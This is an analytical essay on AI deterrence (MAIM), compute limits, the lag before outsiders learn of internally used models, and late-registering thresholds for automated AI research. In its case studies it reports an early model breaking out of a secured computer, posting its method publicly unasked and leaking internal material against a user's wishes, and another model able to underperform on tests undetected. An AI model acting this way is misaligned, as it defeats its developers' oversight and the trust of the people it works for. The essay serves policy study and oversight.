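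A state could draw the line earlier, when a developer trains a model capable of a recursion, which would make it a capability threshold. Abecassis expects this to fail for other reasons. A model trained to program better will probably do AI research better too, so general progress, which MAIM is supposed to leave alone, would cross the threshold. Developers also can't predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task such as finding flaws in software. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting spies' reports of the developers' opinions.

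### Three conditions for a red line

Abecassis uses a checklist of seven conditions from the study of deterrence. Three concern the red line itself: a rival cannot get around it, others can monitor it, and both sides understand it. Abecassis applies these mainly to a red line based on recursion, but they also help compare that line with a model threshold and a limit on computing power.

A rival could get around a ban on recursion fairly easily. It could keep a few people nominally in charge and still gain much of the speed, or it could gain its advantage by using a finished model. A threshold for research ability is harder to get around, since nobody can run a recursion with models that can't do research. But a state might still get ahead with a model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at research. A limit on computing power would cover all of these projects as long as powerful models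 take a lot of computing to train.

Computing power is also easier to monitor than capabilities. Test results sit in a company's files, and chips designing a new model look much the same from outside as chips answering customers, but the chips themselves are harder to hide. NVIDIA designs most of them and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later treaty proposal points out.

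A numerical limit is also easy to communicate, although experts still disagree about some details of how to count. Two governments that relied on a model threshold would have to agree on a test and on how hard the testers should try. If they banned "fully autonomous" research instead, they would have to agree on how much human involvement would put research outside the ban.

### A computing limit in numbers

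The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would set such a limit in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Developers could keep using older models of any size, but could use at most 10²³ operations to train them further.

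These limits are far below what companies already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, used about four times the maximum. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum by 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

The treaty would also require states to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility that inspectors monitor. States would track new chips from the factory onward, and inspectors could shut down a facility if they could not verify what its chips were doing.

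MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits computing power. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. They can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so this limit can apply before the model exists, and developers are less likely to cross it by accident.

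An earlier line is harder to monitor because a rival has to detect fewer chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the maximum if they ran constantly at full speed. At the same rate, a thousand would need about 12 days and would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price. A foreign intelligence service could overlook a thousand chips much more easily than the hundred thousand that might train a frontier model. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor even its 16-chip limit.

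A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a decline of several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but stresses that all such estimates are very uncertain.

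The treaty's limit would delay a dangerous ability for much less time at the faster rates. Suppose the ability now takes 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer could reach the ability within the limit after a little over four years. At 16-fold it would take about 20 months, and at 60-fold less than 14.

The draft treaty therefore also bans some research, including work on training methods that would greatly reduce the computing a general-purpose model needs. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. But inspectors would again have to find out what people were working on, which gives up part of the advantage of counting chips.

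Developers can also get better results from a model by giving it more computing power when people use it, so that it reasons for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that rapid growth in this practice could derail rules based on training. The treaty's drafters write that once someone has trained a model that can largely automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train next. This is their main reason not to delay a pause until the danger is closer, and it weakens with each more capable model that developers train before a treaty takes effect.

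### The price of acting early

In the 2025 critique, Abecassis says only that an earlier line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. The treaty's drafters are more specific, accepting that it would forgo useful capabilities, give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might expose sensitive information, and governments might abuse their new surveillance powers. Exemptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology would reduce the loss, but the halt on more capable general models could last for decades.

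We don't know whether 10²⁴ is the right limit, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated researcher. MIRI admits that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table" but prefers that mistake to setting it too high. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will find that loss far easier to accept than people who expect several more generations of useful and manageable models, and measuring chips can't settle their disagreement.

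The low limit is also a poor indicator of a destabilizing project. About 30 models had passed ten times the maximum by 2025, but none had given any country dominance, and MIRI describes the frontier models of that time as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A state that treated each crossing as an emergency would have had dozens of false alarms. The limit makes more sense as a general ban, which does not require anyone to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

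A general ban is difficult to impose by threat alone. MAIM is meant to deter states from starting something, but a limit this low would require them to stop what their companies already do openly. States have given up weapons they already had under arms-control treaties, but they negotiated those treaties. The draft treaty keeps a version of MAIM's threat for those who defy the ban, allowing targeted cyberattacks or military action against a project to build superintelligence in an emergency or when other methods have failed. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

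### Can inspections support an earlier line?

Hendrycks and Khoja allow for Abecassis's proposal. They write that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, MAIM's recommended inspections could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But Abecassis argues that a state can't credibly threaten to respond when a rival crosses a line if it needs those inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed it. Abecassis thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail and seems to have no precedent.

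Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and add inspections later. That avoids the circularity if spies can see enough to make the early threats believable. They probably could see enough for a limit on very large datacentres, which Hendrycks and Khoja say are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. The start of a recursion inside one would be harder to spot. Their reply therefore works better for a coarse version of Abecassis's line than for their own, though it would not work for clusters of 16 chips.

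The inspections remain mostly a plan. In a 2026 report that discusses AI company employees' call for international pacing, IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the US government prepare verification measures with China.

### Progress in thin slices

An earlier line would not help if a rival could approach and cross it in steps too small to fight over, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Abecassis likewise notes that each new model speeds up AI researchers only a little more than the last.

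Suppose AI systems do 40 percent of a company's research in January and their share rises by five percentage points a month. By the following January they do all of it. A rival that tolerated 60 percent in May would struggle to explain why 65 percent in June justified an attack. If it waited for the research to become fully autonomous, as the definition of a recursion suggests, it would respond only to the final five-point increase.

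Delaney describes another version, in which the United States slowly enlarges its computing capacity and its training runs. A numerical limit has the advantage that everyone could see which training run broke it. But a model trained with ten percent more computing than the limit allows is hardly more dangerous than one trained just below the limit, so a rival would still hesitate to use force. The draft treaty handles this with smaller responses. A state accused of a violation would have five days to answer, and a confirmed violation could bring closer monitoring or sanctions before anyone considered an attack.

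Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. They cite the American threat to answer destructive cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. They also cite the law, where deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" still restrain people, and they consider tax law, which does without such terms, unusually fragile. Delaney adds that NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, yet Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it expected no response.

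These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they are less helpful when a state can't see what its rival is doing. Both sides can observe a power cut or an aircraft over the border, and a court decides what was reasonable after hearing evidence. A government watching a rival's laboratories might have only fragments of intelligence about how much of the research was being done by AI systems. It would be unsure both where the line was and whether the rival had crossed it.

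The nuclear example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, as stated in 2018, to argue that China might not dare to sabotage a US project with a cyberattack. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects the power grid, it may protect datacentres too.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better answer, which is to escalate gradually. A state can respond to a small advance with a small act of sabotage and do more if the advance continues, so it doesn't have to decide whether five more percentage points justify a missile strike. The rival learns from the sabotage that it has gone too far. This largely removes the need for one decisive moment, provided small attacks have some effect. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, each side covertly sabotaged the other, which slowed both projects but halted neither. Abecassis admits the sample is small. Hendrycks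 and Khoja would count even a delay as useful, but a state that feared permanent domination might not.

### The danger of a false alarm

The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the lack of a clear threshold makes MAIM dangerous as well as ineffective. Their 2025 paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, was an early response to the proposal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later restated their argument that no state's intelligence about a rival's progress is likely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia and might mistake an ordinary advance for a bid for dominance. The analysts called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

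Critics also doubted that the threat would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the original commentary as saying that a state would lose about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it would have little reason to give in.

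Hendrycks and Khoja answer the last point by arguing that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Ignoring every warning would also reveal its intentions to its rivals. On false alarms, they say poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States would be tempted to attack in either case, and a known sequence of responses would at least give them time to talk.

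That is a fair defence if states would attack without MAIM. Mazarr doubts they would, because neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat. If they don't expect one, teaching them to watch for a point when they must act could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage. The reply also doesn't answer the original objection, because a state that attacks in stages still has to decide when to begin.

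Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, and expects many of the gains to take years to turn into real power. If that is right, there may be no clear red line, but there is less need for one, because no single advance would let a country dominate the rest. However, this is a forecast, and even many small steps can add up to a dangerous gap between states. Mazarr accepts that the situation would be different if a single, profound threshold did appear.

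Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improves its intelligence, keeps pace in AI and makes its society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. Governments following this approach would still need signs of a rival's progress, but they could act on weaker ones, because strengthening a power grid after a false alarm wastes some money but is far less likely to start a war than bombing a datacentre.

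Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI infrastructure to discourage attacks. This conflicts with every proposal for a red line, because it would make it harder for China to count chips or discover a recursion. China could also hide and disperse its own infrastructure.

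## How long models are used internally before outsiders learn of them

The first premise behind the claim that capability thresholds are late signals is that outsiders learn of a model's ability only after its developer has begun to use it. A company can conceal a finished model by not announcing it, which is easier than hiding a large datacentre. The best-documented case from 2026 supports the premise, although the public waited only four to six weeks.

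METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful model can do harm as soon as it exists. Criminals or spies can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. A company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing a model from sale, but it still risks theft for as long as it keeps the weights. Most company policies at the time called for testing before release. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before their staff used a model widely.

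Three months later, Stix and colleagues gave a reason to expect longer periods of private use. If AI systems can do AI research, the leading company gains most by keeping its best systems to itself, and it may cut back on releases. It could then accumulate economic and political power without the public or the government noticing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published unusually exact dates for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results, staff received the first version on February 24. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, because signs of strong ability during training had worried the company. It had not done this with any earlier model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 42 days after staff began using it.

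On March 26, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of Mythos in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. The company then confirmed that the model existed and that "early access customers" were already trying it. The public therefore learned of Mythos by accident, after 30 days of internal use, and saw the test results 12 days later.

Anthropic offered early access to the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws. Its launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, quotes the April announcement as saying that many of these partners had already used the model for several weeks.

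Anthropic's published assessments were out of date during those weeks. The company's first Risk Report, from February, discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable.

Staff were meanwhile using the model widely in research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which came out with the system card. They often gave it tasks lasting an hour or a day. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. This does not necessarily mean that research progressed four times as fast.

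Anthropic admits that when it first chose to deploy early versions of the model internally, it was "not aware of the level of risk" they posed. It quotes this admission in slightly different words in the risk update.

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents of reckless behaviour, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while in a park. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, it put internal technical material on a public page of the code-sharing site GitHub against the user's wishes. For a few weeks, outsiders could therefore have learned about the model by coming across something it had posted.

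Anthropic had reviewed the model before wide internal use, much as METR recommended, but the review did not reveal this danger. The problem arose during long working sessions on networked computers, which the review's automated tests did not imitate well.

The admission concerns only how early versions behaved, not whether the model could automate research or give one country an advantage over another. Anthropic rates the overall risk from the model's own misconduct as very low, though higher than for its previous models. But a developer can evidently use a model for some time before understanding it, and no disclosure rule would help outsiders during that time.

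### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI disclosed its findings about Astra much faster. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had the Critical level of hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. The announcement came 27 days before the first customers received Astra on September 3, so a capability threshold can alert the public to a model before its release.

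OpenAI's announcement gave no date for the first internal use of Astra. Staff had begun using it by August 7, when OpenAI paused some of their work with it. About a day passed between the finding and its disclosure, but the time between first use and the finding could have been a week or several months.

Some facts about how OpenAI built Astra came out later than the facts about what it could do. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it had restarted a large training run four days earlier, after holding it back for safety work. On September 3, it told reporters that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), also reported that Astra was OpenAI's first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training.

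A government watching for AI systems to take over research would have wanted to know about that supervision of training. If it relied on OpenAI's announcements, it found out almost four weeks after a government watching for dangerous hacking ability had its warning, so in this case hacking ability was the earlier public signal. However, supervising training is only part of AI research, and OpenAI had no published threshold that required it to disclose the supervision.

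### Other cases

Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model because its results are good publicity. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI sold no comparable model at the time. Such an announcement shows rivals some of a developer's best work, but it is poor evidence of heavy internal use, since a model built to solve hard problems may be too slow or awkward for daily work.

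For older models, outsiders mostly know when a model was trained rather than when staff used it. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and another in October, so the gap between training and release was two to nine months, depending on which version Amodei meant. Staff get little use out of a model before its main training ends, so these gaps are rough upper limits on how long each company used the model before releasing it.

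| Model | First internal use | First outside access | First public disclosure | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 or later | Invited testers, before release | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | Unknown | July 2025 | Not at the time of the announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | By March 26, 2026 | March 26 (leak), April 7 (announcement) | None |
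| Astra | By August 7, 2026 | By September 3, 2026 | By August 7, 2026 | September 2026 |

Only the Mythos row has an exact date for first internal use. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an average delay. Some observers guess from rumours and scattered announcements that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones.

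### Whether the delay is growing

These dates don't show that the public is waiting longer to hear about new models. The six weeks for Mythos is shorter than the seven months for GPT-4, but the two periods are measured from different events. Mythos is also unusual because the leak came before the announcement, and Anthropic had a practical reason to announce a model it wanted other companies to use.

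Public access has changed more clearly. Most people could try GPT-4 soon after they heard of it. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations and decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability. It later released a successor in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners, according to its system card. In the meantime, most independent researchers knew that Mythos Preview existed but could not check Anthropic's claims about it.

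A constant delay would also matter more if research sped up. If AI systems made progress ten times as fast, 42 days of private use would hide about 14 months of progress at the ordinary pace, instead of six weeks. Outsiders could then fall much further behind even if companies announced their models as promptly as before.

### What companies must disclose about unreleased models

When staff began using Mythos, Anthropic already had a rule requiring it to publish an analysis within 30 days of judging that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". If it had made that judgment about Mythos on February 24, the deadline would have fallen around March 26, the day Fortune reported the leak. Anthropic published its analysis on April 7.

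It is unclear whether Anthropic missed a deadline, because it may have decided that Mythos didn't qualify. It called the risk very low but higher than before, and readers can disagree about whether that is "significant". The forum post points out a more serious weakness in the rule. The 30 days start when the company makes its own determination, and the policy set no date for making one, so a company could put off the question for months and still comply.

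The post makes a stronger case about a second rule, which required an analysis whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic seems to have treated the limited release of April 7 as a public deployment. But its launch partners had already been using the model for weeks, and software from companies like Apple and Microsoft runs on much of the internet. The policy didn't define "public", so Anthropic could answer that a trial with a few customers doesn't count. The post calls any such distinction unprincipled, though it concedes that the details of the dispute matter little for the risk of human extinction.

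Governments have also begun to ask about internal use, mostly in private. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. A quarterly summary can easily arrive after a model has been announced. If a company had sent one the day before Mythos went into internal use, the next would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after the public announcement.

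The European Union's code of practice has a different weakness. Signatories must tell the European Commission's AI Office how they have used a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, but this report is normally not due until they place the model on the European market. A company that kept its best model entirely to itself might never have to file one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Charnock and colleagues include it among the laws under which developers will report privately to regulators on internal use. The act will also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Developers would therefore report a serious accident quickly, but they would have no incident to report if a model worked exactly as its owner intended.

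An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Auditors might discover that a company had used an unreleased model without proper safeguards, but with a year between audits, this would probably happen long after a rival country needed to know.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces many of these gaps to product law, which assumes that the danger begins when a product reaches the market. Regulators also have little to observe while a model is used only in private. And companies can change an internal model constantly, because no customers depend on a stable version. By the time Anthropic described the worst Mythos incidents in April, it had already replaced the versions responsible. A quarterly summary for regulators may likewise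 describe a model that staff no longer use.

Regulators may have more authority than they have used. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed laws in 2025 and found that the word "deploy" could often cover use inside a company. A regulator would still have to defend that reading against a developer who preferred the narrower one.

Even where a law clearly covers internal use, it may not specify what the company has to reveal. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, in both the Californian and the European reports, companies give scores on tests of AI research ability after each major update to an internal model, and at least every 90 days. Companies would also report how much of their computing power goes to internal models, how long those models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

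Charnock and colleagues would disclose the sensitive parts only to regulators and trusted auditors. They worry that competitors who saw a company shift a large share of its computing to internal work would speed up their own automation. In a standoff like MAIM, a foreign government might take the same figure as a sign that a recursion had started. A disclosure meant to reassure people at home could then provoke the reaction it was supposed to prevent, although secrecy might lead that government to assume something worse.

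Their proposal also covers models that a company already sells, if it also uses them for work such as AI research. This scope is wider than Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment, and it fits the argument about recursion better, because a company could automate its research with a model that anyone can buy. Outsiders could test that model thoroughly and still not know what thousands of copies were doing inside the company.

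### What the public, the home government and a rival would each know

The delay of 30 or 42 days applies to the public. Some officials learned of Mythos Preview earlier, because Anthropic gave it to government organisations for testing and used their results in its own assessment, but the company did not publish the date when it did this. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI said government testing of Astra was still to come, so the US government may have learned of Astra's abilities only shortly before the public did.

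A few private outsiders see more than the public does. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic also cut some passages from the public version of its risk update and promised to show them to some external reviewers. This access depends on the company's consent, so it does little to reassure a foreign government.

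A rival's intelligence service could have learned about Mythos without Anthropic's consent, and before the public did, by reading the files that leaked. Fortune's second article on the leak (2026) reported that these files described an unreleased model as the most capable Anthropic had trained. It is not known whether any foreign service read them. Each early customer also added people who knew about the model and might talk about it.

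A skilled intelligence service might even have obtained the model itself. Anthropic writes that its protections for model weights do not cover the most capable state attackers, such as those who can chain together previously unknown software flaws. A state that stole the weights could run its own tests without waiting for Anthropic to publish its results, so the delay before publication might hardly matter to it.

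But a spy could not tell from a stolen model how its developer was using it. To learn that, the spy would need access to the company's records or to someone who worked there. An intelligence service could therefore know a great deal about Mythos without knowing much about whether Anthropic was approaching a recursion.

All of these cases involve American companies, so they are little help in estimating how soon Washington would learn of an unreleased Chinese model. They are also of limited use to Chinese officials, because the next American company may be less open than OpenAI and more careful with its files than Anthropic.

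A six-week delay in learning of a recursion would matter more to a rival if the recursion were short. In the earlier example of a six-month recursion, a rival that noticed the start had two months left to act after confirming it and deciding on a response. If that rival learned of it six weeks late, it would have less than three weeks. In a two-year recursion, the same delay would still leave it more than 18 months.

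## How late tests and thresholds for automated AI research register

A company can disclose only what it knows about its models, and its tests may detect an ability late, as in the earlier example of a test that missed a dangerous ability for three months. Automated AI research is especially hard to detect in time because companies define it partly by the pace of their research, and they can measure a change in pace only after it has lasted for a while.

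### Why a test can miss an ability

A model sometimes scores low because of how evaluators ran the test. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming task in one attempt out of five. If evaluators allow one attempt per task, it will score about 20 percent. If they allow ten and keep the best, a method called best-of-N, it will score about 89 percent. The second figure is often the better guide to how well the model can do AI research, because a company can try ten changes to a training method and keep the one that works.

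Anthropic found gaps of this sort in October 2024, when it reviewed the first year of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Evaluators had run some tests without best-of-N or without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led it to badly underestimate its models.

Anthropic also admitted in the review that, in one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy then required between the alarm and the danger. Tests show what a model can do now, so establishing the buffer also requires forecasting what a model trained with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic wrote that its techniques couldn't make such forecasts with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities grew smoothly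 with scale.

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that nobody would have to rush. That probably made each round more accurate, but an ability that appeared just after one round could go unnoticed for longer.

A result can also go out of date before anyone reads it. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but they date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". In those 47 days, Anthropic could have trained the model further and built better tools for it. Models may also underperform in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to.

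### When models pass every test

By early 2026, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and its models passed most of the relevant tests. On February 10, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

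The subjective part was mainly a survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on the answers of 16 staff members because Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's tests for them to measure further improvement. In its original review, METR (2026) had objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

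METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Waiting for such reports is a reliable way to judge an old model, but it gives no warning. METR published its review on May 8, more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the considerably stronger Mythos Preview.

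Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments. Anthropic surveyed its staff again, and one of 18 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The others saw weaknesses in handling vague assignments, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking results. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

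Outside evaluators ran into the same limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but failed to get the quick upper bound on the model's abilities that it had hoped for. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it misread some subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended task. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

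Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer who runs out of hard tests should assume a strong possibility of danger. Anthropic instead asked its staff for their opinions of the model. People who use a model every day may well judge its abilities more accurately than a saturated test measures them, but a foreign government can't check their opinions, and another team can't repeat their assessment as it could repeat a test.

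### What the companies count as automated research

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the Critical level of self-improvement by two indicators, either of which is enough. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, quotes both. The "leading indicator" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The "lagging indicator" is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The pace must hold "sustainably for several months".

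Even the first of these, an agent that does research better than any person, might appear long after AI had begun to do most of the company's research, though it would probably appear before months of fivefold progress. The essay dismisses such an agent as too late a signal to act on.

Anthropic's threshold also covers both ability and pace. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other way to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the baseline rate. The doubled rate must exceed both what the company would otherwise expect and its fastest extended progress without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation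 must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

Google DeepMind has two critical levels for machine-learning research, one for automation and one for acceleration, and sets the alert thresholds described earlier slightly below them. All three companies therefore treat a change in the speed of research as a capability threshold, although the change occurs across a whole project and no test of a single model could establish it. This makes Hendrycks and Khoja's contrast between measuring models and watching the process less sharp.

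Crossing the thresholds also has different consequences. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. Anthropic promises to monitor its own research more closely, pursue ambitious security projects and produce reports with outside review. It would delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. A company can more easily accept a threshold that triggers early if crossing it doesn't require the company to stop development.

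On February 10, Anthropic found the lower threshold hard to rule out. Two weeks later, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect, dropping that threshold and keeping only the more demanding one. The policy acknowledges that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, and version 3.4 repeats the remark without adding any.

### How much progress comes before the alarm

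In 26 weeks, research at five times its ordinary pace would produce 130 weeks of ordinary progress, and research at twice its ordinary pace would produce 52. OpenAI doesn't define "several months", and if it meant 13 weeks rather than 26, the totals would be 65 and 26. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation every four weeks, so the company could pass through six generations in half a year before its lagging indicator triggered a stop.

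The LessWrong essay puts the total at roughly three years instead of two and a half. The figure may be rounded up, but there is good reason to expect more than 130 weeks, since research would also make faster progress while it was speeding up from one to five times its ordinary pace. The author expects research to speed up further after that, to ten or twenty times the ordinary pace.

A rival state would notice the difference between the two thresholds. If it started six months behind and kept to the ordinary pace, then after 26 weeks it would be two and a half years behind a leader progressing at five times that pace, or one year behind a leader progressing at twice that pace.

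Anthropic's threshold could be triggered sooner than that, because its policy sets no minimum duration and allows the company to act on a doubling it expects. But when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it reported only that it did not *observe* a "sustained" acceleration of that size. If the company waits for a doubling to last before acting, it is using a lagging indicator, even though its policy allows an earlier one.

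The essay also argues that OpenAI probably could not recognise a fivefold speedup, because the framework gives no way of comparing one generational improvement with another. Even for pretraining, the long first stage of training, Epoch AI's estimate of the pace of efficiency gains has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a threefold range. Developers know less about gains from later training, which account for much of the recent progress.

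This criticism applies even more strongly to Anthropic. With a threefold range of uncertainty, a company could easily mistake a doubling for no change, or no change for a doubling, but a fivefold change would be harder to miss. Lowering the threshold would therefore trigger the alarm earlier but cause more mistakes.

The essay's other complaint is that OpenAI evaluates its own models. The system card for GPT-5.5 credited outside evaluators for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. The framework would also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparable system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

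As a remedy, the author suggests that companies stop when a model's "time horizon" reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. METR defines this horizon as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Two months is the author's guess at how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. With the horizon doubling every three and a half months, the author hoped there were about two years left.

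The proposal is clearer than OpenAI's wording, but somebody would have to write test tasks that take people two months, and METR was already short of hard tasks in June. No one from OpenAI answered in the comments. One commenter wanted to stop immediately, arguing that each new model makes a later pause harder. The response was that a pause now would be ideal but a future red line was more politically acceptable.

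### Why a fourfold gain in productivity need not double progress

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, yet the company decided that the model had not crossed a threshold set at twice the rate of progress. February's policy had defined that threshold ambiguously, as a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. On April 2, five days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised the policy to make clear that the threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities.

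If the threshold had referred to productivity, and the staff's reports were accurate, Mythos Preview would have crossed it easily. Anthropic says the revision didn't significantly change the policy's substance. Anthropic has a good case for its reading, since rivals are affected by how fast models improve, not by how much each employee gets done.

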